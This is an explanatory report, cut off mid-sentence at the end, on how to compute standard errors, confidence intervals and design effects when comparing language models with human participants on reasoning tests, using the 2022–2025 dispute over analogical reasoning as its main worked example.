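# Comparing language models with people on reasoning tests: sample sizes, standard errors and confidence intervals

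## The data behind a comparison of people and a model

To find out how well a large language model reasons, researchers often give it a test that people have also taken, such as a set of analogies, logic puzzles or number patterns. A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer written questions. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong, then plot the share of correct answers for people and for the model side by side, with an error bar on each. They usually conclude simply that the model does better than people, worse, or about as well.

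Any conclusion about how a model compares with people rests on a sample. Other people would have scored somewhat differently, other problems would have been easier or harder, and the model might answer differently on a second attempt. Statisticians developed most of the methods for handling this variation long before language models existed. The methods fit models awkwardly, because a group of participants is a sample of many people, while a model is a single system that can answer as many problems as researchers give it.

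### The data table

The raw data form a table. Each row is one participant (a person who took the test) or one run (a complete pass of the model through the problems), and each column is one problem. Each cell is a trial, which is one answer to one problem, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Accuracy is the share of trials scored 1.

Here is an invented example with five participants, two runs of a model and four problems.

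| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Chen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Dina | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Emil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All five people | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Model, run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Model, run 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

There are two ways to compute the human average of 0.60. Averaging each row first gives five personal scores, from 0.25 to 1.00, which describe how much people vary. Averaging each column first gives four problem scores, from 0.20 to 1.00, which describe how much problems vary. Because every cell is filled, averaging either set of scores gives 0.60.

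The three ways of averaging give different results when cells are missing. If Emil gives up after Problem 1, his personal score becomes 1.00 because he got his only problem right, and the average over participants rises to 0.75 even though nobody reasoned any better. The average over problems is 0.69. Of the 17 remaining trials, 12 are right, so pooling them gives 0.71. Published comparisons normally have missing cells, because each participant usually sees a small fraction of the problems.

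### Which people, which problems, which run

Chance affects the table in three ways. The first is the choice of people. A different five people would have produced different rows, and a conclusion about "people" applies to the population the participants came from, such as students at one university or adults who take paid surveys online.

The choice of problems also adds random variation. Researchers commonly write a program that generates hundreds of problems from a template, then draw a sample from them. They can use sampling statistics to generalize from the problems used to all the problems the program could produce. Generalizing further, to a whole kind of reasoning such as analogy, requires an argument that the template captures that ability, because no one has drawn a random sample from all possible analogies.

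A model's answers can also vary from run to run. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece and picking one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable piece, so a second run nearly repeats the first. At higher settings the runs differ, as the two invented runs do on Problems 3 and 4, even though their totals agree. A conclusion from one run at temperature zero is about one model, with one wording of the question and one setting, and repeating the run does not produce a sample of models.

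The precision of an average therefore depends on what it is used to estimate. A study with a thousand participants and four problems can precisely estimate how the population does on those four problems and still provide little evidence about how it would do on a fifth.

### Four measures of chance

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores differ from one another. In the invented table, the five people's scores differ from their average of 0.60 by 0.40, 0.15, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.35. The squares of these differences add up to 0.325. Dividing by 4, one fewer than the number of people, gives 0.081, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.285.

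The standard error measures how much the average would vary if researchers repeated the study with new samples. For independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores: 0.285 / √5 = 0.127. With 99 participants whose scores had the same spread, the standard error would fall to 0.029. The standard deviation would stay at about 0.285, because recruiting more people does not make their scores more alike.

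This calculation treated the people as the sample. If we treat the problems as the sample instead, the four problem scores (1.00, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20) have a standard deviation of 0.365, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.183. Both standard errors are for the same average of twenty cells. The smaller one estimates how much that average would vary with five new people and the same problems, and the larger one estimates how much it would vary with four new problems and the same people.

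Researchers compute a 95% confidence interval with a method that, over many repeated studies, captures the true value 95% of the time. For large samples, the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. With only five scores, the multiplier rises to 2.78 because five scores give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval for the invented participants is 0.60 ± 0.35, from 0.25 to 0.95, which excludes very little. With 99 participants, it would run from 0.54 to 0.66.

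The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Suppose four students at one university score 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and four at another score 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. The averages differ by 0.20. If the university made no difference, all 70 ways of splitting the eight scores into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of them give a gap of 0.20 or more, the observed split and the same split with the universities swapped, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the two universities are equal, because the calculation assumes that they are.

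### The dispute over analogical reasoning

A dispute that began in 2022 illustrates all of this, and its study designs and numbers are public. Two groups of critics and one group of defenders gave letter puzzles to people and to OpenAI's models.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023) compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy problem. In digit matrices, a text version of a well-known intelligence test, the solver fills in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid. In letter-string problems, the solver is told that a b c d becomes a b c e and has to say what i j k l becomes. Most people answer i j k m, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. The other two kinds used word pairs and short stories.

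For the letter strings, 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles each attempted 28 problems. For the matrices, 40 undergraduates each attempted 32. GPT-3 scored above the student average on both, although students' scores varied widely and the best students solved every matrix. It was weaker on stories that shared a causal structure but no subject matter. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had acquired an "emergent ability" to solve new analogies without specific training.

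The critics suspected that GPT-3's training text had contained similar puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by asking for the same transformations in a shuffled alphabet, which began x y l k w b f z t n j r q. They also enlarged the step from one letter to two. GPT-3 answered 50 instances of each problem type, and 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington answered 18 problems each. On the shuffled alphabet with the larger step, GPT-3 scored below 0.1 on four of the six types. It did well only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, which need only letters already in the string. Human scores stayed high throughout.

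Hodel and West used the human scores in an unusual way, as a check that the altered problems were still solvable. They rejected the idea that scoring above or below people is evidence about whether a model can reason. They pointed out that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, yet no one would conclude that children cannot reason about new problems. This objection weakens the inference from scores to reasoning ability, but it does not affect the narrower question of whether one average is higher than the other and by how much.

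In a later and larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) recruited 263 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid volunteers, and excluded four who failed attention checks. Each person solved 14 letter-string problems. Some used the ordinary alphabet, others an alphabet with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others a made-up sequence of symbols. On the simplest problems, across all these alphabets, accuracy was 0.754 for people, 0.488 for GPT-3 and 0.452 for its successor, GPT-4. The human figure comes from 1,876 trials and each model figure from 2,140.

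The results on the digit matrices were more mixed. On the original format, GPT-4 scored 0.810 and people scored 0.715, in line with the first study. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 0.477, while people scored 0.771. Lewis and Mitchell published the final version of their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

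The defenders answered that the shuffled alphabet tests something besides analogy. To find the letter two places after r in an unfamiliar order, the solver has to locate r in a list and count, and language models of that generation counted badly. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run small programs (*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, *PNAS Nexus*). Without being told to, it used programs to look up the positions of letters, and it solved the shuffled problems at what they called a "roughly human level" (P = 0.92 for the difference from people). GPT-4 without the ability to run code got 21.7% right, and the code-running version got 22.5% when told not to run code.

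The last comparison is good evidence for the diagnosis about counting, because almost everything except the use of code stayed the same. The phrase "roughly human level" is instead based on two averages that happened to be close, from two samples of very different design.

### Who answered what in the shuffled-alphabet study

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) describe the full design in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, a preprint with the same title as the 2025 article. In one condition, the interval size was 1 and the transformation moved one step along the shuffled alphabet, so if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q. In the other, the interval size was 2 and the transformation moved two steps, so t n j r should become t n j a. A program generated 600 problems for each condition, 100 for each of six types: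 extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, fixing a letter that breaks the sequence, and sorting.

Ninety-nine people recruited through Prolific took the interval-size-1 condition, and 97 others took the interval-size-2 condition. Each received six problems, one of each type, drawn at random from the pool. Webb and colleagues state that they used no statistical method to choose the sample sizes in advance.

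| | Interval size 1 | Interval size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99 participants × 6 problems = 594 trials | 97 participants × 6 problems = 582 trials |
| GPT-4 | 300 problems | 300 problems |
| GPT-4 with code execution | 60 problems | 60 problems |

The code-running model has the smallest sample because the researchers had to type each problem into the ChatGPT website by hand. OpenAI did not yet offer them the model through its API, which lets a program send questions automatically. Sometimes the model responded that the pattern was too uncertain and gave no answer. The researchers then had it try again until it answered, except for one problem that they counted as wrong after five refusals. People did not get second chances, though a reluctant participant could guess.

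Each person answered 6 of the 600 problems, or 1%. A problem received about one human answer on average, and if the draws were independent, about 37% of the problems in the first condition received none. When only one person answered a problem and got it wrong, we can't tell whether the problem was hard or the person happened to do badly.

Grouping the columns by problem type gives a full table, because every participant answered exactly one problem of each type. It also exposes how uneven the problems are. The preprint's lists of errors imply these scores for GPT-4 with code execution, out of ten problems in each cell:

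| Problem type | Interval size 1 | Interval size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort | 3 | 3 |
| All types | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

The accuracy of 0.67 in the first condition is thus an average over six problem types, of which the model nearly always solved three, usually solved one, usually failed one and never solved one. The same model would have scored much lower on a test with more sorting problems and fewer successor problems. It scored only one point for extending the sequence by two steps because, in the nine failures, it did not run code to measure the step and assumed that it was one.

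The content of a cell also depends on which answers count as correct. Letter-string puzzles have no single correct answer, and Lewis and Mitchell note that the original scoring followed the researchers' own intuitions about which answer showed abstract reasoning. For example, a solver who sees the second and fourth letters change places may reasonably swap the same positions in the next string, when the researchers wanted the string sorted. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 with code execution made, 23 followed some valid rule of this kind. Counting those as correct would raise its accuracy over both conditions from 0.58 to 0.78. Human scores would rise too, since about 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's work were of the same sort, so a different scoring rule could widen or narrow the gap.

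The sample sizes in the 2025 article are less certain. Its main text gives the same 99 and 97 participants but no count of problems for the models. The percentages reported for GPT-4 and for the version told not to run code, 21.7% and 22.5%, fit 130 and 135 correct answers out of 600, and a test on those counts reproduces the reported P value of 0.73. With 120 problems each, the same percentages would give a P value of about 0.88. Each of those models therefore probably answered 600 problems, 300 in each condition. It is unclear how many problems the model answered with code execution switched on. The only documented count is the preprint's 60 per condition, but the P value for that model's difference from people changed from 0.496 in the preprint to 0.92 in the journal, so either the data or the analysis changed between the two versions.

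All of these models have long been superseded by systems that reason far better, so their scores are of historical interest. GPT-3 was already unavailable by the time Lewis and Mitchell ran their digit matrices. Researchers still make comparisons of the same form. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. They had to enlarge the set of story problems to get the statistical power they wanted, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

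Some of the gaps between people and newer chatbots are too large to need much statistics. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports results on a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. In English, people got 19.0% right, Claude 98.3% and Gemini 100%. In Russian, people got 49.1% and ChatGPT 45.3%. If the four groups in the Russian test were of equal size, people gave 26 correct answers and ChatGPT gave 24, so whether they differ on the task is as open a question as it was for GPT-4 and the shuffled alphabet.

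## The human average and its standard error

Webb and colleagues calculated error bars for average human accuracy on letter-string puzzles from how much participants' scores varied. Lewis and Mitchell calculated theirs by treating all the answers as one large sample. If some participants are better at the puzzles than others, this method makes the average look more precise than it is.

### Two error bars for one average

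Webb and colleagues compute the standard error across participants, from one score per person. For the five invented participants in the table above, it was 0.127.

Lewis and Mitchell pool all participants' trials and compute a binomial confidence interval, which treats each trial as an independent draw with the same chance of success. For accuracy p and N trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). The invented table has an accuracy of 0.60 over 20 trials, so its pooled standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/20), or 0.110. That is about 14% smaller than the participant-based standard error for the same 20 answers.

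Lewis and Mitchell also applied their method to Webb and colleagues' data. In the original study, 57 students each solved six of the simplest letter strings, which Lewis and Mitchell replotted as 342 pooled trials. The error bars on the two charts are hard to compare by eye because Webb and colleagues draw one standard error on either side of the human average, while Lewis and Mitchell draw a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. A range of one standard error captures the true value in only about 68% of repeated studies. Webb and colleagues also put 95% intervals on the model's results in their own charts, so readers have to roughly double the human error bars before comparing them with the model's.

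### Why pooled trials overstate the evidence

Lewis and Mitchell's 1,876 trials on the simplest problems came from about 259 people, who answered several problems each. The binomial formula therefore doesn't suit these trials, though it would if 1,876 people had each answered one problem.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that ten people answer 100 problems each, and five get everything right while the other five get everything wrong. Accuracy is 0.50 over 1,000 trials, and the pooled standard error, which treats the trials as independent, is 0.016. But each person's first answer predicts their other 99, so those 990 answers add no information. The standard error across the ten participants is 0.167, about ten times as large, and it correctly describes how much the average would vary with ten new people.

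This mistake of treating dependent observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) examined the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. He found the mistake in 12% of them and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to be certain.

The two methods agree when each participant contributes only one trial, because every personal score is then 0 or 1 and the standard deviation of the scores is almost exactly √(p(1 − p)). This is the case in some of Webb and colleagues' charts, such as those that break the letter-string problems down by type of transformation. Each of the 57 students answered one problem per type, so the choice of formula makes practically no difference. The methods also agree, apart from random variation, when participants answer many problems but all have the same chance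 of solving each one.

Whether repeated answers count as independent also depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* explains that measuring the same mouse several times is a problem when the researcher wants to learn about mice in general, but not when the conclusion is only about that mouse. Similarly, a study could treat one participant's answers as independent evidence about how those 259 participants would do on more problems of the same kind. Lewis and Mitchell draw conclusions about "humans", so the participants are their sample.

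### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The size of the error depends on how alike one person's answers are. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures this as the share of the variance in the answers that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if everyone is equally able and 1 if each person solves either everything or nothing, as in the extreme case above.

A value of 0.2 implies large differences in ability. With this value and an average accuracy of 0.75, people's long-run success rates have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so many people would solve 60% of the problems and many others over 90%.

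The effect of ρ on the standard error follows from adding up variances. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and a single trial with accuracy p has variance v = p(1 − p). Take two trials from one participant. If the two answers are unrelated (ρ = 0), their total has variance 2v. If the second answer always matches the first (ρ = 1), the total is twice the first answer, and its variance is 4v because doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four. For values of ρ in between, the variance of the total is 2v + 2ρv.

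For m trials, picture a square grid with m rows and m columns, in which each cell pairs one trial with another. The m cells on the diagonal pair a trial with itself, and each adds v to the variance of the participant's total. The other m(m − 1) cells pair two different trials, and each adds ρv. The sum is mv + m(m − 1)ρv, which equals mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent trials would have given mv. The factor in square brackets is the design effect:

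design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Different people's answers are independent, so averaging over participants adds no covariance terms, and the variance of the overall average is also multiplied by the design effect. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect, which gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes its two limits for patients grouped by medical practice. The effective sample size is close to the number of patients when those in the same practice are no more alike than patients from different practices, and it falls to the number of practices when the patients within each practice are identical. In a reasoning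 study, participants correspond to practices and trials to patients.

A researcher who knows the design effect can also use the formula to find ρ, which is the design effect minus 1, divided by m − 1. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* estimates ρ in this way for Australian general practice. In the invented table, the participant-based variance is 1.35 times the pooled one, and each person answered four problems, so ρ is about 0.35/3, or 0.12, though an estimate from five people is very rough.

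### How alike are one person's answers on a reasoning test?

Published comparisons of people and models seldom report ρ, but results from ordinary reasoning tests give an idea of its size. The International Cognitive Ability Resource offers a free 16-question test that includes matrix problems and sequences of letters and numbers, which resemble the problems in the analogy dispute. *Development and validation of the conversation questionnaire* reports that a large online sample averaged 8.21 correct answers on this test, with a standard deviation of 3.77. If the answers had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 2.0. The observed variance is 3.56 times the variance expected under independence, so ρ is (3.56 − 1)/(16 − 1), or 0.17.

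Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a test's questions separate strong from weak participants, gives another way to estimate ρ. In the same sample, alpha was 0.81, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of questions. In a different sample, described in *Beginning of the Pandemic*, it was 0.78, which corresponds to 0.18. These correlations are not exactly comparable to the 0.17, because alpha disregards differences in difficulty between questions, but all three suggest that ρ is close to 0.2 on a mixed reasoning test.

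That is high by the standards of research on groups. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.20 in practice. As one would expect, two answers from one person are more alike than the results of two students who share a seminar. The value for letter strings could be quite different from that for a general test, and it would probably be lower among students at one selective university than among adults of all backgrounds.

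### Lewis and Mitchell's intervals

For the simplest letter strings, Lewis and Mitchell report a human accuracy of 0.754 with a 95% interval from 0.734 to 0.773. The pooled formula reproduces this interval. The standard error is √(0.754 × 0.246/1,876) = 0.0099, and 1.96 times that is 0.019, or about 2 percentage points on either side.

To correct this for differences between people, we need the number of trials per person. If 259 people gave the 1,876 answers, each gave about 7.2 on average. This figure is approximate because the paper's counts of people and trials do not quite match. Its human trials add up to 3,946 across all levels of difficulty, but 259 people who solved 14 problems each would have produced only 3,626.

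The table shows the interval for several assumed values of ρ. Lewis and Mitchell have published their data, so readers could calculate the actual value from the individual answers.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective number of trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 1.00 | 1,876 | 0.734 to 0.773 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 1,155 | 0.729 to 0.779 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 834 | 0.725 to 0.783 |
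| 0.4 | 3.50 | 536 | 0.718 to 0.790 |

If ρ is 0.2, the interval extends about 3 points either side of the average, making it 1.5 times as wide as the published one. It would be slightly wider if some people answered more of the simplest problems than other people did, because those with many trials would have more influence on the average. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, which describes an observational study of stroke patients, allows for this by using Kerry and Bland's version of the design effect. If the standard deviation of the number of trials per person were half the average number, the design effect would rise from 2.25 to 2.6.

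None of this undermines the paper's main result on these problems, since the best model scored 0.488, but the correction matters for a smaller difference in the same paper. On the digit matrices, people scored 0.715 (interval 0.693 to 0.738) on the original format and 0.771 (interval 0.745 to 0.797) when the blank was in a random position. Taken at face value, these non-overlapping intervals show that people did better when the blank moved, yet Lewis and Mitchell describe human accuracy as roughly constant.

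Their description is easier to defend once we allow for differences between people. Each participant solved ten matrices, all in one format, so a ρ of 0.2 gives a design effect of 2.8. The intervals widen to 0.68–0.75 and 0.73–0.81. The 5.6-point improvement has a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 11.4 points, compared with 2.2 to 9.0 from the pooled calculation. The data are therefore consistent with no change or with a fairly large improvement.

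Researchers in other fields also try several values of ρ when they cannot measure it. In *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, the final dataset no longer recorded which of 12 sections each of the 536 participants belonged to, so the researchers tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.10. Over that range, the effective sample size fell from about 373 to about 100. The researchers warned that such an analysis shows how much grouping could matter, not its actual effect.

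### 4,600 games from 46 people

The design effect grows with the number of trials per person, so correcting for it matters most in studies where a few participants each complete many trials. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played a guessing game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, and after 2 to 15 presses the player has to name the biased one. Fifty people took part in a one-hour live competition, and the 46 who finished played 100 games each. They named the right button in about 61% of their 4,600 games.

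Guiomar and colleagues used the bootstrap, which replaces a formula with a simulation, to get intervals for the differences between people and models. A computer draws 4,600 games at random from the 4,600 that people played, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method has the same flaw as the binomial formula because the computer drew individual games regardless of who had played them. For the human success rate of 61%, either method gives an interval of about ±1.4 points.

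With 100 games per person, even a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 4,600 games are equivalent to about 770 independent ones. The interval grows to ±3.4 points. Having each person play more games would hardly narrow the interval, because it would still be ±3.2 points after an unlimited number. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* concerns medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. It shows that a ρ of only 0.01 multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with 10 observations per group, 1.41 with 100 and 3.31 with 1,000.

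We can roughly estimate ρ from the spread of the players' scores. If all 46 players had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a gap of about 22 points between the best and worst scores. The actual gap was about 40 points, from about 37% to about 77%. That suggests a design effect of about 3.4, a ρ of about 0.025 and an interval of ±2.6 points. The estimate depends heavily on two extreme players, and most of the others scored between 55% and 67%, so ρ could well be lower.

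The correction also differs between the study's measures. Guiomar and colleagues measure separately how well players choose which buttons to press and how well they use the resulting evidence. In choosing buttons, people on average came within 1.5 points of the best possible result. That leaves little room for large differences between them, so the published intervals for this measure are probably about right. People lost more, 5.8 points on average, when turning the evidence into a final answer, and this is probably where good and bad players differ most. Some of the study's comparisons on this measure involve small gaps. For example, gpt-oss-20b with extended reasoning lost about 2.6 fewer points than people did, with an interval from 1.1 to 4.0 points. The corrected interval is wider and may include zero.

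This is easy to fix when the data show who played each game. A computer repeatedly draws 46 people at random with replacement, keeping each person's 100 games together. The resulting interval reflects the differences between people without an estimate of ρ. Researchers can also compute one score per person and use the standard error across participants, as Webb and colleagues did.

### What the participant-based standard error leaves out

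The standard error across participants estimates how much the human average would vary with a new sample of people. Whether it also includes the variation from a new sample of problems depends on how the researchers assigned problems to participants.

If every participant solves the same problems, a standard error calculated from the spread between people does not include the uncertainty from the choice of problems. An easy set raises everyone's score together, so the spread between people does not show that the set was easy. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* gives the example of a study of whether men are taller than women in which 200 participants measure the height of the same man and the same woman. The 200 measurements give a very precise estimate of the difference between those two people, but almost no information about men and women in general. For a reasoning test,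 if the problems a program can generate differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.20, the average difficulty of six randomly chosen ones has a standard error of 0.20/√6, or 0.08, and recruiting more participants does not reduce it.

Giving every participant the same problems can even make the standard error across participants smaller than the pooled standard error. If a test consists of one problem that everybody solves and one that nobody solves, every participant scores 0.50, and the standard error across participants is zero. Zero is correct for these two problems, because new participants would also score 0.50 on them, but it is a poor guide to how they would do on two other problems.

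Lewis and Mitchell's story analogies come close to this situation. People gave 720 answers about the original stories and got 78% right, and pooling the answers gives an interval of about ±3 points. But there were only 18 story problems, so each received about 40 answers. The design effect applies here too, with answers grouped by problem instead of by person. If answers to the same problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, an assumed value, the design effect would be 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and the interval would be closer to ±7 points. Lewis and Mitchell note that 18 stories are too few for useful statistics on the size of their effects.

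When each participant gets a different random selection of problems, the standard error across participants includes most of the variation due to the choice of problems. People who draw easier problems tend to score higher, which widens the spread of personal scores. Webb and colleagues used this design for the shuffled alphabet, giving each participant six problems drawn from a pool of 600. With the same assumed spread in difficulty, the choice of problems adds only about 0.01 to the uncertainty, because the answers are scattered over several hundred problems. Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string problems were mostly spread out in the same way, although the 268 human answers on the simplest problems with made-up symbols covered at most 40 different problems.

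Even with this design, the standard error accounts for new problems of the same six types, but not for other kinds of letter puzzle.

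## Which people the human score describes

The standard error of a human average measures only how much the average would vary if researchers tested new people from the same source under the same conditions. People from a different source may do better or worse, and so may the same people if they have more reason to try. Researchers also have to choose how to turn a group's scores into a single human score. They usually take the average, but some recent comparisons use the score of the best person, or of the middle person among those who succeeded.

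### Students and paid volunteers

Webb and colleagues tested undergraduates, who received course credit. Lewis and Mitchell paid adults on Prolific $7 for the letter strings and $6 for the digit matrices, for sessions of up to half an hour. They accepted only people who spoke English as a first language, lived in one of six mainly English-speaking countries and had a 100% approval rate, meaning earlier researchers had accepted all their work.

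The Prolific participants scored higher than the students on the digit matrices and on the simplest letter strings. The two groups scored about the same on harder letter strings, such as those where the solver has to apply a change to numbers or to a longer string. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the difference on the simplest problems may come from the procedure or the participant pool.

The data can't separate these explanations because the two groups differed in several ways. The students solved 28 letter strings or 32 matrices, while the Prolific participants solved 14 letter strings or 10 matrices, so the students had more time to get tired or bored. For each matrix, the students also had to write an answer and then pick one from a list. The Prolific participants knew they would lose their payment if they failed an attention check.

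The difference between the two human samples was large enough to reverse one conclusion. On the simplest letter strings, GPT-3 outscored Webb and colleagues' students. Its odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 1.76 times theirs, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 2.46. Lewis and Mitchell's participants outscored GPT-3 on the same kind of problem in the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell's prompt also listed the alphabet, but GPT-3 had scored about the same as in Webb and colleagues' study when they used the original wording, so most of the change seems to have come from the people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still outscored the Prolific participants on the original matrices.

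### Pay and effort

A human score depends on effort as well as ability, and how researchers pay people affects how hard they try. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, gave language models and five students the cases from a detective board game. They paid the students by the hour, so that nobody had a reason to rush, and paid the top scorer on each case double. Afterwards they suspected that the bonus had backfired, because a player who expected to lose had little reason to try. Students who spent 50% longer on a case scored about 0.60 points higher on average, on a scale where the group's average was 1.43. With five players, it is impossible to tell whether the extra time improved the answers or the better detectives enjoyed taking longer.

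The bonus in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) caused a different problem. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games, called environments, that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. Members of the public played them for 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each environment they solved. A few hurried through many environments and abandoned the harder ones. The foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme and excluded their sessions, but skipping hard games to find easy ones is a reasonable way to collect $5 bonuses. The remaining data describe people who persisted, so they are better suited to measuring what people can do than what people usually do.

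### Who gets left out

Forty-three students completed Webb and colleagues' first matrix experiment, and the published average covers 40 of them. The researchers excluded the other three because they got nearly every answer wrong and seemed to be answering at random, for example by rearranging the same three digits for every problem.

If the three scored close to zero, excluding them raised the average by about 7.5%, for example from 0.56 over 43 students to 0.60 over 40. The remaining scores are also more alike, so the standard error is smaller. Neither effect helped the paper's conclusion, since GPT-3 outscored the students and a higher human average narrows its lead. The same exclusion would deserve more suspicion in a study that concluded that people beat the model.

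Lewis and Mitchell instead hid two attention-check questions among the problems and rejected anyone who failed them, which removed four people from the letter-string study and one of 301 from the matrix study. Because the checks are separate from the problems, this rule does not remove people for being bad at analogies. But it keeps participants who read the checks and guess at everything else.

One of Lewis and Mitchell's charts, which compares their participants with Webb and colleagues' students, appears to include the three students whom Webb and colleagues had excluded. It gives the students 258 trials on one-rule matrices and 430 on three-rule matrices. Each student attempted 6 of the former and 10 of the latter, so these counts fit 43 students, while 40 would have given 240 and 400. Including the three would lower the students' scores by up to 7% and account for part of the gap between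 the two groups.

### Six ways to summarize the same people

The invented table of five people and four problems at the start of this report gives several human scores, depending on how we summarize the results. The model in that table scored 0.75 on both runs.

| Human summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five people | 0.60 |
| Median (the middle person) | 0.50 |
| Majority (share of problems that more than half solved) | 0.50 |
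| Share of problems that at least two people solved | 0.75 |
| Best individual (Ana) | 1.00 |
| Share of problems that at least one person solved | 1.00 |

The model scores higher than people on the first three summaries, the same on the fourth and lower on the last two. All six are correct calculations from the same 20 answers, but each describes something different.

The mean is the score to expect from a person picked at random. The median is the middle person's score, and a few extreme scores hardly change it. Among 43 students, it is the 22nd-highest score. Removing the three lowest scorers moves it to halfway between the 20th- and 21st-highest scores, which usually changes it much less than the mean.

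A majority vote describes a group, and its result depends on the group's size. If each person has a 60% chance of solving a problem, the majority of independent solvers is right 68% of the time in a group of five, 85% in a group of 25 and 98% in a group of 101. If each person has a 40% chance, larger groups do worse. The result can also change if researchers take the most common answer instead of requiring more than half. On Problem 3 of the invented table, two of the five people were right, which is not a majority. If the other three gave three different wrong answers, the right answer would still be the most common.

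The best individual's score and the share of problems solved by at least one person both describe the upper end of human ability, but they can differ. If Ana had missed Problem 2, the best individual score would have been 0.75, but every problem would still have had at least one solver.

### The best of n people

Both of these upper-end summaries rise with the number of people tested. If each person independently has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the best individual's score, suppose that people's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

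| People tested | Expected score of the best individual | Chance that at least one solves a problem with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.89 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The people in every row are equally able on average, and only the sample size changes, so "the best human score" means little without the number of people tested.

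Part of the rise is luck. If 57 equally able students each had a 60% chance of solving each of 28 problems, the best of them would still score about 0.81, and would probably score about 0.60 on a second test. Comparing the best of many people with a single run of a model therefore gives the people many more chances at a lucky score.

### The best expert in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, deliberately chose the best person. They measured how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments. In each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert decides which experiments to run, and the same separate AI agent writes and runs the code for everyone. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. The main measure is how much computing an attempt needs to reach a given result. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier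 is 2.

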